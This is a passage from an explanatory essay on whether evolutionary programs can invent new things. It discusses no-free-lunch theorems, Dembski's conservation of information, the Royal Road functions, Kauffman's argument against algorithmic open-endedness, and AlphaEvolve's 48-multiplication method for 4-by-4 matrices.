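| How the computer picked tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it seldom practised them, presumably because an agent that can collect wood for a pickaxe can also collect seven pieces of wood.

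Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, let language models invent the tasks instead of building them from POET's fixed list of obstacles. One model proposes a task based on earlier successes and failures, and another writes the code for a simulated world and its rewards. A check then compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. People still supplied the first few tasks, the instructions and the physics simulator, and the agent in the main experiments was a robot with six possible actions.

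With OMNI, researchers no longer have to define novelty for each new problem. This is a real gain, because the model can judge tasks they never thought of. But people still shape its judgements, which draw on human writing and, in the Minecraft test, on examples the researchers gave it of how to choose. The researchers had decided in advance which 15 tasks were interesting, so the test measured how closely the model's judgements matched theirs. The match was almost perfect, and training with the model's judgements worked about as well as training with the researchers' own list.

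Agreement with people is useful for finding things they will value. It is less reassuring for novelty in kind, because a model trained on existing text may not recognise the value of something no one has written about. People also start with tastes they learned from others, but a visitor to Picbreeder could grow tired of faces and begin to like frogs. The language model in OMNI learns nothing from the tasks it selects, so its preferences do not change during a run.

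## Does the programmer supply the answer in advance?

Every system described so far began with human choices, such as an encoding, a score, a behaviour descriptor or the physics of a simulated world. Some critics conclude that evolutionary programs only return information that people put into them. The philosopher and mathematician William Dembski has developed this objection furthest. In *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012), he argues that searches succeed "not by creating information but by taking advantage of existing information".

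Dembski is a prominent advocate of intelligent design, the view that a designer made some features of living things. He uses the argument against both natural evolution and software. His aims don't affect whether the mathematics is right, and the mathematics resembles a theorem that researchers in evolutionary computation accept.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over every possible problem. They consider a finite set of candidates, and a problem is a function f that gives each candidate one of a finite number of scores. A search method looks up one candidate's score at a time. It can use all the scores it has seen to decide where to look next, but it never looks at the same candidate twice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*,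 gives a version that amounts to

Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B), with both sums taken over every possible function f.

Here A and B are any two search methods, m is the number of candidates each has looked at, Φ is any measure of performance that depends only on the scores seen, and E is the average over chance. So on average a genetic algorithm does no better than looking at candidates at random. Even a method that always moves towards low scores would, on average, do just as well at finding high ones.

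The smallest interesting case has three candidates, a, b and c, that each score 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. A fixed method tests a, then b, then c. An adaptive method tests c first, then b if c scores 1 or a if c scores 0, and then the remaining candidate.

| Scores of a, b and c | Scores in the order the fixed method sees them | Scores in the order the adaptive method sees them |
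|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 001 | 100 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 010 | 001 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 011 | 110 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 010 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 101 | 101 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 110 | 011 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 111 | 111 |

Across the eight functions, each method yields each of the eight possible sequences exactly once. Both therefore find a 1 on the first look for four functions, on the second for two and on the third for one, and both fail on the remaining function, which has no 1. They also tie on any other measure of performance.

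Every other pair of methods would also tie. Someone who knows the method and the sequence of scores can work out the function. The method determines the first candidate, so the first score belongs to that candidate. That score determines which candidate the method tries second, and so on. Two different functions therefore can't produce the same sequence. There are eight functions and eight possible sequences, so any method produces each sequence exactly once across the eight functions. The same argument works for any finite number of candidates and scores. A method that makes random choices is a mixture of methods that make none, so it has the same average.

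### When some methods are better

The tie depends on counting all eight functions equally. If the scores never fall from left to right, only 000, 001, 011 and 111 remain. The adaptive method, which starts at c, then finds a 1 on its first look for three of the four functions, while the fixed method, which starts at a, does so for only one.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for a tie when the functions in a set are equally likely. The set must be closed under permutation, meaning that if it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling that function's scores among the candidates. The set of four fails because it contains 001 but not 010. Only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets that can be formed from the eight functions are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint report that the share is negligible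 for larger problems, and that the kinds of problem that arise in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

This is the basic reply to anyone who uses the theorem to argue that evolutionary algorithms can't work. Wolpert himself says that nobody should read the theorem as a claim that all problems are equally likely. But he also warns that showing real problems have some structure does not justify any particular method, because the method has to suit that structure. The fixed method does badly on the four rising functions even though they are highly structured. In his view, decades of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, have presumably produced methods that suit the cases researchers care about. So it is still reasonable to ask why a given method suits a given problem.

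### Conservation of information

In *Conservation of Information in Search*, Dembski and Marks (2009) proposed a measure of how well a search method suits a problem. Let p be the probability that blind search finds the target and q the probability that the method does. The method's active information is log₂(q/p), so each bit doubles the chance of success.

Their simplest example is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, and a thief who has time for eight tries. With 100,000 combinations, p is 8/100,000. If the thief learns that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain and q is 8/3,125. The chance is now 32 times as high, so the hint is worth 5 bits. A false hint can have negative active information. If the digits are actually all odd, the thief would have done better without the hint.

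So far, active information only measures how much a method outperforms blind search. The controversial claim is that finding a better method is at least as hard as finding the target blindly. Dembski imagines somebody who wants item 6 out of six items. Rolling a die finds it with probability 1/6. A machine that delivers item 6 half the time, and each of the others a tenth of the time, would be better. But there are six such machines, each most likely to deliver a different item, and somebody has to find the right one. Dembski multiplies the 1/6 chance of picking the right machine by its 1/2 chance of delivering item 6 and gets 1/12, which is worse than the die.

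That calculation omits the wrong machines, which deliver item 6 a tenth of the time. They add 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12, so the total is 1/6, the same as with the die. The corrected example still supports the idea that information is "conserved", because picking a machine at random neither helps nor hurts on average. It also explains the general theorem. If the average chance over a collection of searches is p, then at most a fraction p/q of them can have a chance of q or more, just as at most a tenth of a population can earn at least ten times the average income.

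The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that somebody picks a search at random from a collection that treats every target alike. Dembski makes the same assumption when he compares a search to a treasure map. For every correct map, he says, there are many with the cross in the wrong place. Those wrong maps matter if the mapmakers placed their crosses at random, but not if the map comes from the pirate who buried the chest.

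The word "information" can also mislead. Tom English used the phrase "conservation of information" for a related result in *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* (1996). He later added a preface calling the paper's claims about information erroneous. In his revised view, a search method is biased towards looking in certain places, and that bias can suit a problem without containing any information about it. For example, somebody who always digs under oak trees will find more treasure if pirates prefer to bury it there, even if she knows nothing about pirates.

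### The weasel program

The most famous target of the objection is a program in Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). It evolves a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". It starts with a random string of letters and spaces and makes copies with occasional errors. It then keeps the copy that most resembles the line and repeats the process.

The line has 28 characters, and each can be one of 26 letters or a space. That makes 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings, so a blind guess has to overcome log₂(27²⁸) ≈ 133 bits. Dembski and Marks analyse a version in which the computer freezes each correct letter and replaces the others at random. The probability of having the whole line after Q tries is then

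q = [1 − (26/27)^Q]²⁸.

After 100 tries, q is about 0.52. A hundred blind guesses at the whole line have about an 8 × 10⁻³⁹ probability of success, so the program has about 126 bits of active information. Dawkins described no rule for freezing letters. In his version a correct letter can mutate, but selection usually preserves it.

The 126 bits come from the target sentence, which is in the code, and from the score, which counts matching letters. Dembski and Marks point out that anyone told which letters are correct after each guess can find a phrase of any length in at most 26 guesses, by trying all As, then all Bs and so on. Any position still unfilled after Z must be a space.

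The objection is therefore correct about this program, which is a bad example of invention because it produces only what its author had typed in. Dawkins wanted to show how much faster selection works when it accumulates small improvements than when it has to get everything right at once, and the program does show this. He also warned that it was misleading in another way, because it works toward a distant target and evolution has none.

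### Smooth landscapes

Evolution in nature has no target sentence, but it does need a suitable fitness landscape. If every mutation changed fitness completely at random, natural selection would achieve very little. Dembski therefore thinks smoother landscapes need an explanation.

The biologist Joe Felsenstein and Tom English replied in 2015 in *Fitness surfaces and searches*. They imagine a creature with 1,000 DNA bases. Each base can change to any of three others, so 3,000 sequences are one change away. In each generation the creature moves to the fittest of these if it is fitter than the current sequence. After one move from a random starting point, the creature is 3,001 times as likely as a single random guess to have reached its target, the fittest of all 4¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences. In English's simulations on completely random fitness landscapes, the creature typically stopped at a peak fitter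 than 99.98% of all sequences.

Those two results are less impressive than they look. The creature examined 3,001 sequences to make its first move, and 3,001 blind guesses would have had the same chance of hitting the target. On average, the best of 3,001 random sequences also beats about 99.97% of all sequences. The no-free-lunch theorem predicts this for a random landscape.

Smoothness makes the difference. In the most favourable case, with no local peaks, the creature can reach the target in 49 moves from any of about 10¹⁰⁷ starting points, examining roughly 147,000 sequences on the way. The same number of blind guesses would improve the odds by a factor of only about 147,000, compared with 10¹⁰⁷ for the creature.

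Felsenstein and English argue that real landscapes are fairly smooth because in ordinary physics most forces weaken with distance and most things barely affect each other. *Conservation of arguments*, a 2025 reply to Dembski on the same website, explains that in a random landscape, changing one base of a human genome would have the same effect on fitness as changing about 2.25 billion bases at once. Genes that affect earwax would also interact strongly with genes that affect the kidneys.

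This is a good reply, because it explains why natural selection suits the problems organisms face without assuming that anyone picked it from a list of possible searches. Dembski can still ask why physics is like that. Felsenstein and English answer that this is a question for cosmologists, and that biologists need only explain what evolution does in the universe we have.

The reply needs adjusting for software, because a person does write the physics there. Sims wrote the rules for water, joints and collisions for his virtual creatures, and those rules helped make some bodies better swimmers than others. But a rule for how water resists a moving block does not describe a fin, and it applies to every body that could be built from blocks, including ones Sims had never imagined.

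### Searches without a fixed target

Active information requires a target that blind search can hit or miss, and a world with emergent fitness has none. Dembski nevertheless lists Tierra and Avida among the programs that merely redistribute information. This criticism applies more strongly to Avida, whose researchers rewarded simpler functions that led to the hardest one. Ray wrote Tierra's instruction set and its rule for deleting programs, but no rule that favoured parasites. An observer could call parasites the target afterwards and calculate how improbable they were, but could do the same for anything else that evolved.

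Fitness that changes over time is not enough to give one search method an advantage. Wolpert and Macready proved in a second theorem that all methods tie again when averaged over every way the scores could change during the search. But the theorem covers only changes that do not depend on which candidates the search has already tried, whereas in Tierra they do, because a parasite can reproduce only if there are hosts for it to exploit.

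The no-free-lunch theorem also does not hold for some forms of coevolution, in which candidates compete against each other. Wolpert points to proofs that some methods are better than others in these cases, even on average over all possible problems. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025), a paper on designing algorithms automatically, says the same about some problems with several goals.

A toy contest shows how this can happen. Two strategies each face two opponents, and every match is a win or a loss, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of results. A method is given the result of one of the first strategy's matches and must then choose a champion, which succeeds only if it beats both opponents. If the method keeps the first strategy after a win and switches after a loss, its champion succeeds in 6 of the 16 cases. If it does the opposite, its champion succeeds in only 2. The first rule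 does better because the known match counts towards the champion's final record, so a strategy that has already lost cannot succeed. In ordinary search, by contrast, a candidate's score gives no information about candidates the method has not tried.

This narrow exception applies when a population trains a champion for a later contest, as when game-playing programs practise against themselves. The theorem still holds in typical biological coevolution, where there is no champion. Defenders of conservation of information reply that one match reveals only part of a strategy's score, and that all methods tie again if the matches needed for a complete score are counted. Coevolution is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no search method can be better than another in general, but the case for novelty in nature does not depend on this exception.

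### The Royal Road

Researchers who use genetic algorithms have raised a different doubt, about recombination, or crossover. In his building-block hypothesis, John Holland proposed that genetic algorithms work by finding short, useful pieces of a solution and joining them into larger ones. If he was right, crossover would be a source of invention. Holland, Melanie Mitchell and Stephanie Forrest designed a family of problems called Royal Road functions that should have suited the method perfectly.

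The simplest, R1, uses strings of 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. A string scores 8 points for each block that is all ones and nothing for an incomplete block. The best string is all ones and scores 64. Crossover should help, since it can combine a complete first block from one string with a complete second block from another.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest compared a genetic algorithm with three simple hill climbers, which keep a single string and change one bit at a time. They ran each method 200 times.

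| Method | When it accepts a change | Average evaluations to find the best string |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Selection and crossover in a population | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climber | Best improvement among all one-bit changes | Never found it within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climber | First improvement it finds | Never found it within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climber | Any change that does not lower the score | 6,179 |

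The random-mutation hill climber won by a factor of ten. Most one-bit changes to a string leave its score the same, because they neither complete nor break a block. The other two hill climbers reject such changes and get stuck, whereas it accepts them and drifts until it happens to complete a block. It needs about 301 evaluations to complete one block alone. Later blocks take longer because more of its changes are wasted on blocks that are already complete. The expected total is about 301 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 6,550, close to the measured average.

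The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of what the researchers call hitchhiking. When one string completed a block, its descendants soon took over the population, carrying copies of its other bits too, including zeros where ones were needed. The strings were then so similar that crossover could produce few new combinations.

Mitchell and Forrest's *Fitness Landscapes* describes an idealised version that avoids this problem. It generates a new random string each time, saves any complete block it finds and immediately joins it to the blocks it already has. This needs only about 700 evaluations, but the programmer must specify in advance which blocks to save. The genetic algorithm was supposed to find and save them through selection, without that information.

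A real genetic algorithm can do better under other conditions. Mitchell and colleagues tried a harder problem, R4, with 128 bits and a smaller reward for each advance, so that a lucky string did not take over so quickly. The genetic algorithm reached the middle levels much faster than the hill climber and reached the third of four levels about twice as often. Neither method got to the fourth within a million evaluations.

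Mathematicians later proved that crossover can help, using problems in which strings just short of the best one score badly. Suppose that strings of eight bits score well with six ones, badly with seven and best with eight. Then 11111100 and 00111111 are both local optima. If the computer cuts both in the middle and swaps the tails, one child is 11111111. According to *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (2026), the first proof for this kind of problem assumed that crossover happened far more rarely than it does in practice. Later proofs cover realistic rates, but many of them rely on mutation to keep the population varied. *Many Objective Problems Where Crossover is Provably Essential* (2024) constructs problems that have many goals and require crossover.

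Recombination can therefore produce something new that mutation would take a very long time to reach, but only if the population still contains different useful parts and the encoding lets crossover join them without breaking them. The Royal Road results show that having useful building blocks isn't enough. They don't show that recombination is useless, since the researchers tested a particular kind of genetic algorithm on R1, an artificial problem.

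### The test and the answer

The objection is right that a programmer's choices shape what evolution can find. The encoding sets an absolute limit, since a string that lists eight parcels can never represent hiring a second van. The score determines which parts of the search space the population is likely to reach, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no score-driven method is good at everything. Dembski and Marks recommend that researchers report how hard a problem is for blind search and how much problem-specific help their program receives. This advice is useful even to people who reject the rest of the argument, because such reports make a program like the weasel easy to recognise.

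A search can still produce something new. Suppose a programmer wants two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. The programmer can write a test that multiplies any pair and compares the result with 8,633, without knowing that the answer is 89 and 97, whereas nobody could write Dawkins's test without knowing the sentence. Active information does not distinguish these cases, because it measures only how far a search outperforms blind guessing. Layzell likewise could not have derived a radio from his formula for an oscillator.

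Dembski could reply that 89 and 97 were already implicit in 8,633. He cites the biologist Peter Medawar, who argued in 1984 that mathematical systems produce only the logical consequences of their starting points and so create no new information. The claim is true in that sense of "information", but it also means that nobody has ever discovered anything by proving a theorem. Turing's reply to Lovelace also applies, because people who know a fact still have to work out what follows from it.

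The argument also applies to people. Wolpert extends the no-free-lunch theorems to scientists: if one scientist predicts experiments better than another in some possible universes, the other does better in the rest. A human engineer who finds a good antenna more often than blind guessing would also has active information, and we could ask where it came from. Dembski wants to trace the information in living things to an intelligent source, but the mathematics does not exempt intelligent searchers from the same question.

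## Can a fixed program be as open as living evolution?

The encoding of an evolutionary program fixes its search space before the first run. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman and several colleagues argue that living evolution has no fixed space, because organisms keep creating possibilities that nobody could have described beforehand. If they are right, artificial worlds stop producing new things because they are programs, and a bigger computer or a richer world would not help.

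### Uses that nobody can list

Kauffman (2013) argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, search for a new one. People can use a screwdriver to turn screws, open a can of paint or wedge a door. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Kauffman reasons that the number of uses is indefinite and that uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order.

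Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, had already applied this reasoning to life. Their argument has five steps:

1. Before physicists can write a law of motion, they must state which quantities matter and what values those can take. For balls on a billiard table, the quantities are positions and momenta.
2. In evolution, the quantities that matter are the functions of an organism's parts, such as pumping blood.
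3. The possible uses of a part are indefinite and unordered, so no algorithm can list them.
4. Selection acts on whole organisms and can favour any use that helps them survive and reproduce, so new functions keep arising from unlisted uses.
5. Nobody can therefore state the possibilities of evolution in advance, and no law entails its course.

Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, which keeps a fish at a steady depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish after water got into some of them, leaving a sac that held both water and air. A worm might later evolve to live only in swim bladders. The bladder would make the worm's evolution possible without causing it, which they call "enablement". They ask whether anyone could name every such change of function that might occur in humans over the next three million years, and expect everyone to say no. They also deny that anyone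 can calculate the odds of these changes, because that would require knowing all the possible outcomes, as a gambler does with a six-sided die.

Longo and colleagues accept that physics may fully explain how an existing heart works. They deny only that it entails the evolution of hearts.

### The inference to artificial intelligence

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend the argument to software. Organisms build and repair themselves, so some things are good or bad for them. This gives even bacteria goals in a minimal sense, and lets them use things in new ways when that serves those goals. On this view, an algorithm has no goals of its own. It works with objects, properties and operations that somebody has defined, and everything it does follows from those definitions.

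A planning program that has been told only that an engine block can serve as a paperweight cannot deduce that the block can also crack coconuts. Someone would also have to tell it that the block has hard, sharp corners and that such corners break coconuts. Roli and colleagues compare software to a box of LEGO bricks, which allows a huge number of combinations but contains no sticky tape and no knife for cutting the bricks.

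They conclude that artificial general intelligence, which they take to include choosing one's own goals, is impossible for any system equivalent to a standard computer. They also conclude that artificial worlds can never be truly open-ended. They argue that programs in Avida could exploit "new" food sources only because the experimenters had defined them as food. Johannes Jaeger has kept to this position. His *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) again contrasted self-making organisms with algorithms. According to the notes to a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), he still thinks that organisms, unlike AI, can judge which problems are relevant.

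### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be computed"

An algorithm can list things that have no natural order. English sentences have none, but a program like the one that prints every possible book could print every string of letters and spaces, starting with the shortest. It would eventually print a description of every use of a screwdriver that somebody could describe in English, though it could not pick those descriptions out from the nonsense.

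Longo and colleagues could reply that future functions may need words that do not exist yet. But a program could also list every possible genome without any word for what the organisms do, because genomes are strings of four letters. They would answer that functions matter in evolution and DNA sequences alone do not. That may be true, but then the limit is in our vocabulary of functions, which nobody can complete in advance and which evolution does not need to run.

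A computer may easily produce members of a set even when no algorithm can list the whole set. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that no algorithm can list all the programs that run for ever and only those. Yet a beginner can write one of these programs in a single line.

Evolution didn't need a list of the lung's possible uses to turn it into a swim bladder. It only needed some fish to survive and reproduce more than others. A program that tries variants and copies the ones that work doesn't need such a list either.

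Two later papers, *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) and *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024), make the even stronger claim that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce the evolution of life, because nobody can list the uses of an object. The 2024 paper appeals to the axiom that two sets are equal if they have the same members, but that axiom does not require anyone to be able to list the members. Mathematicians routinely use the set of all real numbers, which provably cannot be put in a list.

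These objections still allow the weaker claim that life seems capable of transformational novelty, since nobody today can write down all the terms people will need to describe later organisms. But this gives no reason to think that a program is incapable of it.

### Short rules with long consequences

Conway's Game of Life shows how much can follow from a short program. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. The rules contain no term for movement, but a pattern of five cells called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. People have built a working computer that uses streams of gliders as signals. Everything on the grid follows from the rules and the starting pattern, although "signal" and "computer" appear in neither. Similarly, the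 laws of physics might produce swim bladders without containing any term for them.

Roli and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They say that a program's behaviour may surprise people, and may be discoverable only by running it, but still follows from the rules. This is true, but theorems also follow from their axioms, and proving one is still a discovery. The claimed difference from life then depends on showing that an organism's behaviour does not follow from physical law in the same way. Longo and colleagues point to mutations caused by random quantum events. But a computer can also take random numbers from a quantum device, so chance alone does not distinguish programs from organisms.

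### Contact with the physical world

A program connected to physical equipment can exploit properties that its programmer never defined, as Layzell's evolved radio did. Roli and colleagues do not discuss that case, but they argue that giving a program a body would not help. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might hit the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it would have no way to determine that these properties are relevant to the task and that pushing the block to the left is not. If the solution takes several steps and none of them brings measurable progress, the robot can succeed only by luck.

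This shows that the search is hard, not that it is impossible. Natural selection has the same trouble when the intermediate stages of an adaptation bring no benefit. Layzell's circuits needed no concept of an aerial, because picking up radio waves immediately raised their score. Roli and colleagues could fairly object that Layzell had chosen the score and that nothing mattered to the circuits themselves. But that objection concerns goals and does not depend on whether anyone can list the uses of a thing.

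They make a similar reply about machine learning. A learning system can detect patterns that nobody listed, but people choose its training data and the function that measures its success. If a language model suggests cracking coconuts on an engine block, for instance, they could trace the idea to the human writing it learned from. They also claim that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs and do not come from a history of internal organisation. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replies that a language model's learned parameters are such a history. That is a good answer to the claim about memory, but it does not address the claim about self-maintenance, since a language model does not have to act to keep itself in existence.

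### Would the argument rule out brains?

People find new uses for screwdrivers, and they do so with brains made of a finite number of cells that obey physical laws. If a computer could simulate those cells accurately enough, the simulation would find new uses too. Anyone who argues that no computer can do this therefore has to show that some process in the brain is impossible to compute.

Roli and colleagues accept the consequence and say that organisms are not equivalent to computers. They cite the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that the organisation of a living thing "has no largest model", so that every formal model leaves out some behaviour. They also accept that computers can reproduce many, perhaps most, of an organism's behaviours, and that scientists can always extend a model to include one it missed. But showing that every model we write down is incomplete does not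 identify a process that no computer could carry out. They do not name a chemical reaction in a cell that would be impossible to simulate, even in principle.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar point about a book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that machines cannot achieve general intelligence because nobody can model the human brain perfectly. Rapaport replies that they show this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, but not that it is logically impossible.

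Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that nobody may be able to distinguish a real agent from a sophisticated imitation. They answer that their account explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a reason for biologists to use the concept of agency, but it does not help answer the question about novelty, because an imitation that behaved exactly like an evolving organism would produce just as many new things. Their argument covers only standard computation. They think it might not apply to robots built from living cells, though people might not be able to control such robots.

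### What the proofs establish

Two formal results seem to support the idea that novelty is beyond algorithms, but they are about detecting and predicting it.

Holloway and Marks (2018), in *Observation of Unbounded Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms is Unknowable*, proved that no algorithm can detect unlimited novelty. They used a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which shows that any given algorithm can certify the complexity of a string only up to some limit. A string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a typical string of a million random bits has a complexity of about a million bits.

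To see why, suppose that a detector 50,000 bits long never makes a mistake and can certify some strings as needing a program more than a million bits long to print them. Somebody could write a program that runs the detector on every possible string in turn and prints the first one it certifies. That program would be only slightly longer than the detector, perhaps 51,000 bits, yet it would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million, so no such detector can exist.

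This limits only what an algorithm can confirm. A program that prints every possible string will print strings of every complexity, because there are too few short programs to generate every string. But we can't identify the most complex ones. The limit also applies to an algorithm that examines genomes, so it does not distinguish software from life.

In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) ask when an algorithm can predict adaptation. They first define a system as open-ended if its complexity always eventually exceeds any level it has reached. The program that prints every string passes this test, so they also require that complexity not fall back significantly. They also use measures that give random strings a low score. One of these, sophistication, counts only the structured part of a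 string's description and leaves out the noise.

A state M of the system counts as adapted to an environment E if a short program can compute E from M. That is, K(E | M) ≤ ε, where K(E | M) is the length of the shortest such program and ε is a chosen limit. Suppose that a system is adapted at times δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on, and that its adapted states are open-ended in the strong sense. The main theorem is that no algorithm can compute this sequence of times. If one could, a fixed rule would produce the i-th adapted state from the number i. Many values of i have no pattern in their digits, so the corresponding states would be a fixed rule plus noise, and their sophistication would repeatedly drop.

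So unpredictability is necessary for strong open-endedness, at least by these measures. The theorem doesn't show that it is sufficient, or that programs cannot be open-ended. But if a program is adapted at every step, its states cannot be strongly open-ended, because the times at which it is adapted are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which an algorithm can compute. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give an example of a strongly open-ended system, but running it would require solving Turing's halting problem, which no computer can do. It is still not known whether an ordinary program could be strongly open-ended.

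They also prove that some fully specified, deterministic programs become adapted at times that no general method can predict, even with complete information about the program and its environment. This result counts against using unpredictability to separate life from computation.

### Open-endedness as a product of evolution

The arguments so far treat openness as something a system has or lacks from the start. Pattee and Sayama (2019), in *Evolved Open-Endedness, Not Open-Ended Evolution*, point to many cases in the history of life in which openness was a result of evolution. Symbolic language is a striking example, since the first cells had nothing like it. Sentences can refer to other sentences, so what people can describe is not limited by how complex their surroundings are.

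In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), Borg, Buskell and colleagues apply the idea to human culture. Many animals learn from each other, but Borg and colleagues argue that only human culture has changed from a bounded system into an unbounded one. A person can learn from any number of people, not just two parents, and can combine and change ideas within one lifetime. Borg and colleagues also accept the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution is an algorithmic process that can run in any material. Kauffman and his colleagues reject that view.

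If this is right, programmers only need to give a world rules under which open-endedness could evolve, rather than build it in themselves. Those rules would probably have to let evolution change how variation and inheritance work. In many artificial worlds, a person fixes the rate and kinds of mutation for the whole run. Packard and colleagues describe Taylor's alternative, in which organisms carry the instructions for varying their own code, so their ability to evolve can itself evolve.

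The proposal also makes a plateau harder to interpret, because a world that has stopped producing new things might be about to evolve a way past the obstacle. Without independent signs that this is happening, anyone could use that possibility to excuse any failure. The timescale is also discouraging, since life had existed for billions of years before human culture became open-ended.

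## Evolution with language models proposing the changes

In a standard genetic algorithm, mutations are random. That works for strings of bits, but a random change to ordinary program code usually breaks the program. Since 2022, researchers have used language models to write the changes instead, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. A model trained on a large amount of human code can take a program, its score and any error messages, and propose an edit that a programmer might have made.

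*Evolution through Large Models* (2022), by Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and colleagues, was an early example of using a language model to propose changes, in this case to programs that built simulated walking robots. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), by Yu, Gong and colleagues, describes its language models as "intelligent mutation operators". Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) applied the approach to mathematics. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), it combined a language model with evolutionary search and an automatic evaluator. The evaluator is essential because language models often write code that looks right but is wrong.

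### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch evolved one function at a time. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced in May 2025, can evolve whole programs. A person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. The system then repeats five steps:

1. **Database.** It stores programs together with their scores.
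2. **Prompt.** It takes some of the better programs from the database and puts them into a request for an improved version.
3. **Edit.** Language models propose changes to the code. A fast model, Gemini Flash, contributes many ideas, and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, contributes fewer but better ones.
4. **Evaluation.** The evaluator runs each new program and gives it a score.
5. **Selection.** Correct programs with high scores enter the database. Separate subpopulations or a MAP-Elites grid keep the collection varied.

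In mathematics, the evolving program often searches for an answer. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that this saves money. Each call to a language model is expensive, but once the model has written a good search program, a computer can run it cheaply on many candidates.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or square tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Used repeatedly, his method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.807 steps.

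Methods like Strassen's multiply a weighted sum of entries from one matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the other, do this R times, and combine the R products. Finding such a method means solving

T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + u₂⊗v₂⊗w₂ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R.

Here T is a fixed table that describes matrix multiplication, u and v hold the weights for the two sums, and w determines where each product goes in the answer. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the starting program can be an off-the-shelf optimiser that adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch between the two sides. AlphaEvolve evolved the optimiser over 15 mutations, changing, among other things, how it sets the initial weights and how it measures the mismatch.

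The result was a method with R = 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Repeated on larger matrices, it takes about n^2.792 steps. Across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, the evolved programs matched the best known method in 38 cases and beat it in 14.

Google DeepMind presented the 48 as an improvement on Strassen's method, the best previously known "in this setting". That qualification matters, because Shmuel Winograd had published a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications in 1968. It uses the identity

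x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so it needs two bracketed multiplications, or 32 in all. Terms like x₁x₂ and y₁y₂ each depend on only one row or column, so a computer can work them out once and reuse them. These take two multiplications for each of the four rows and four columns, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

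But the identity assumes that x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true for numbers but generally not for matrices, so nobody can apply Winograd's method to blocks to build up to larger matrices. A 48-step method had existed for 57 years, but AlphaEvolve's was the first that works on blocks and can therefore be repeated on larger matrices.

For very large matrices, AlphaEvolve's exponent of 2.792 was never a record, since theorists had already reached about 2.37 by other routes.

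### Results on other problems

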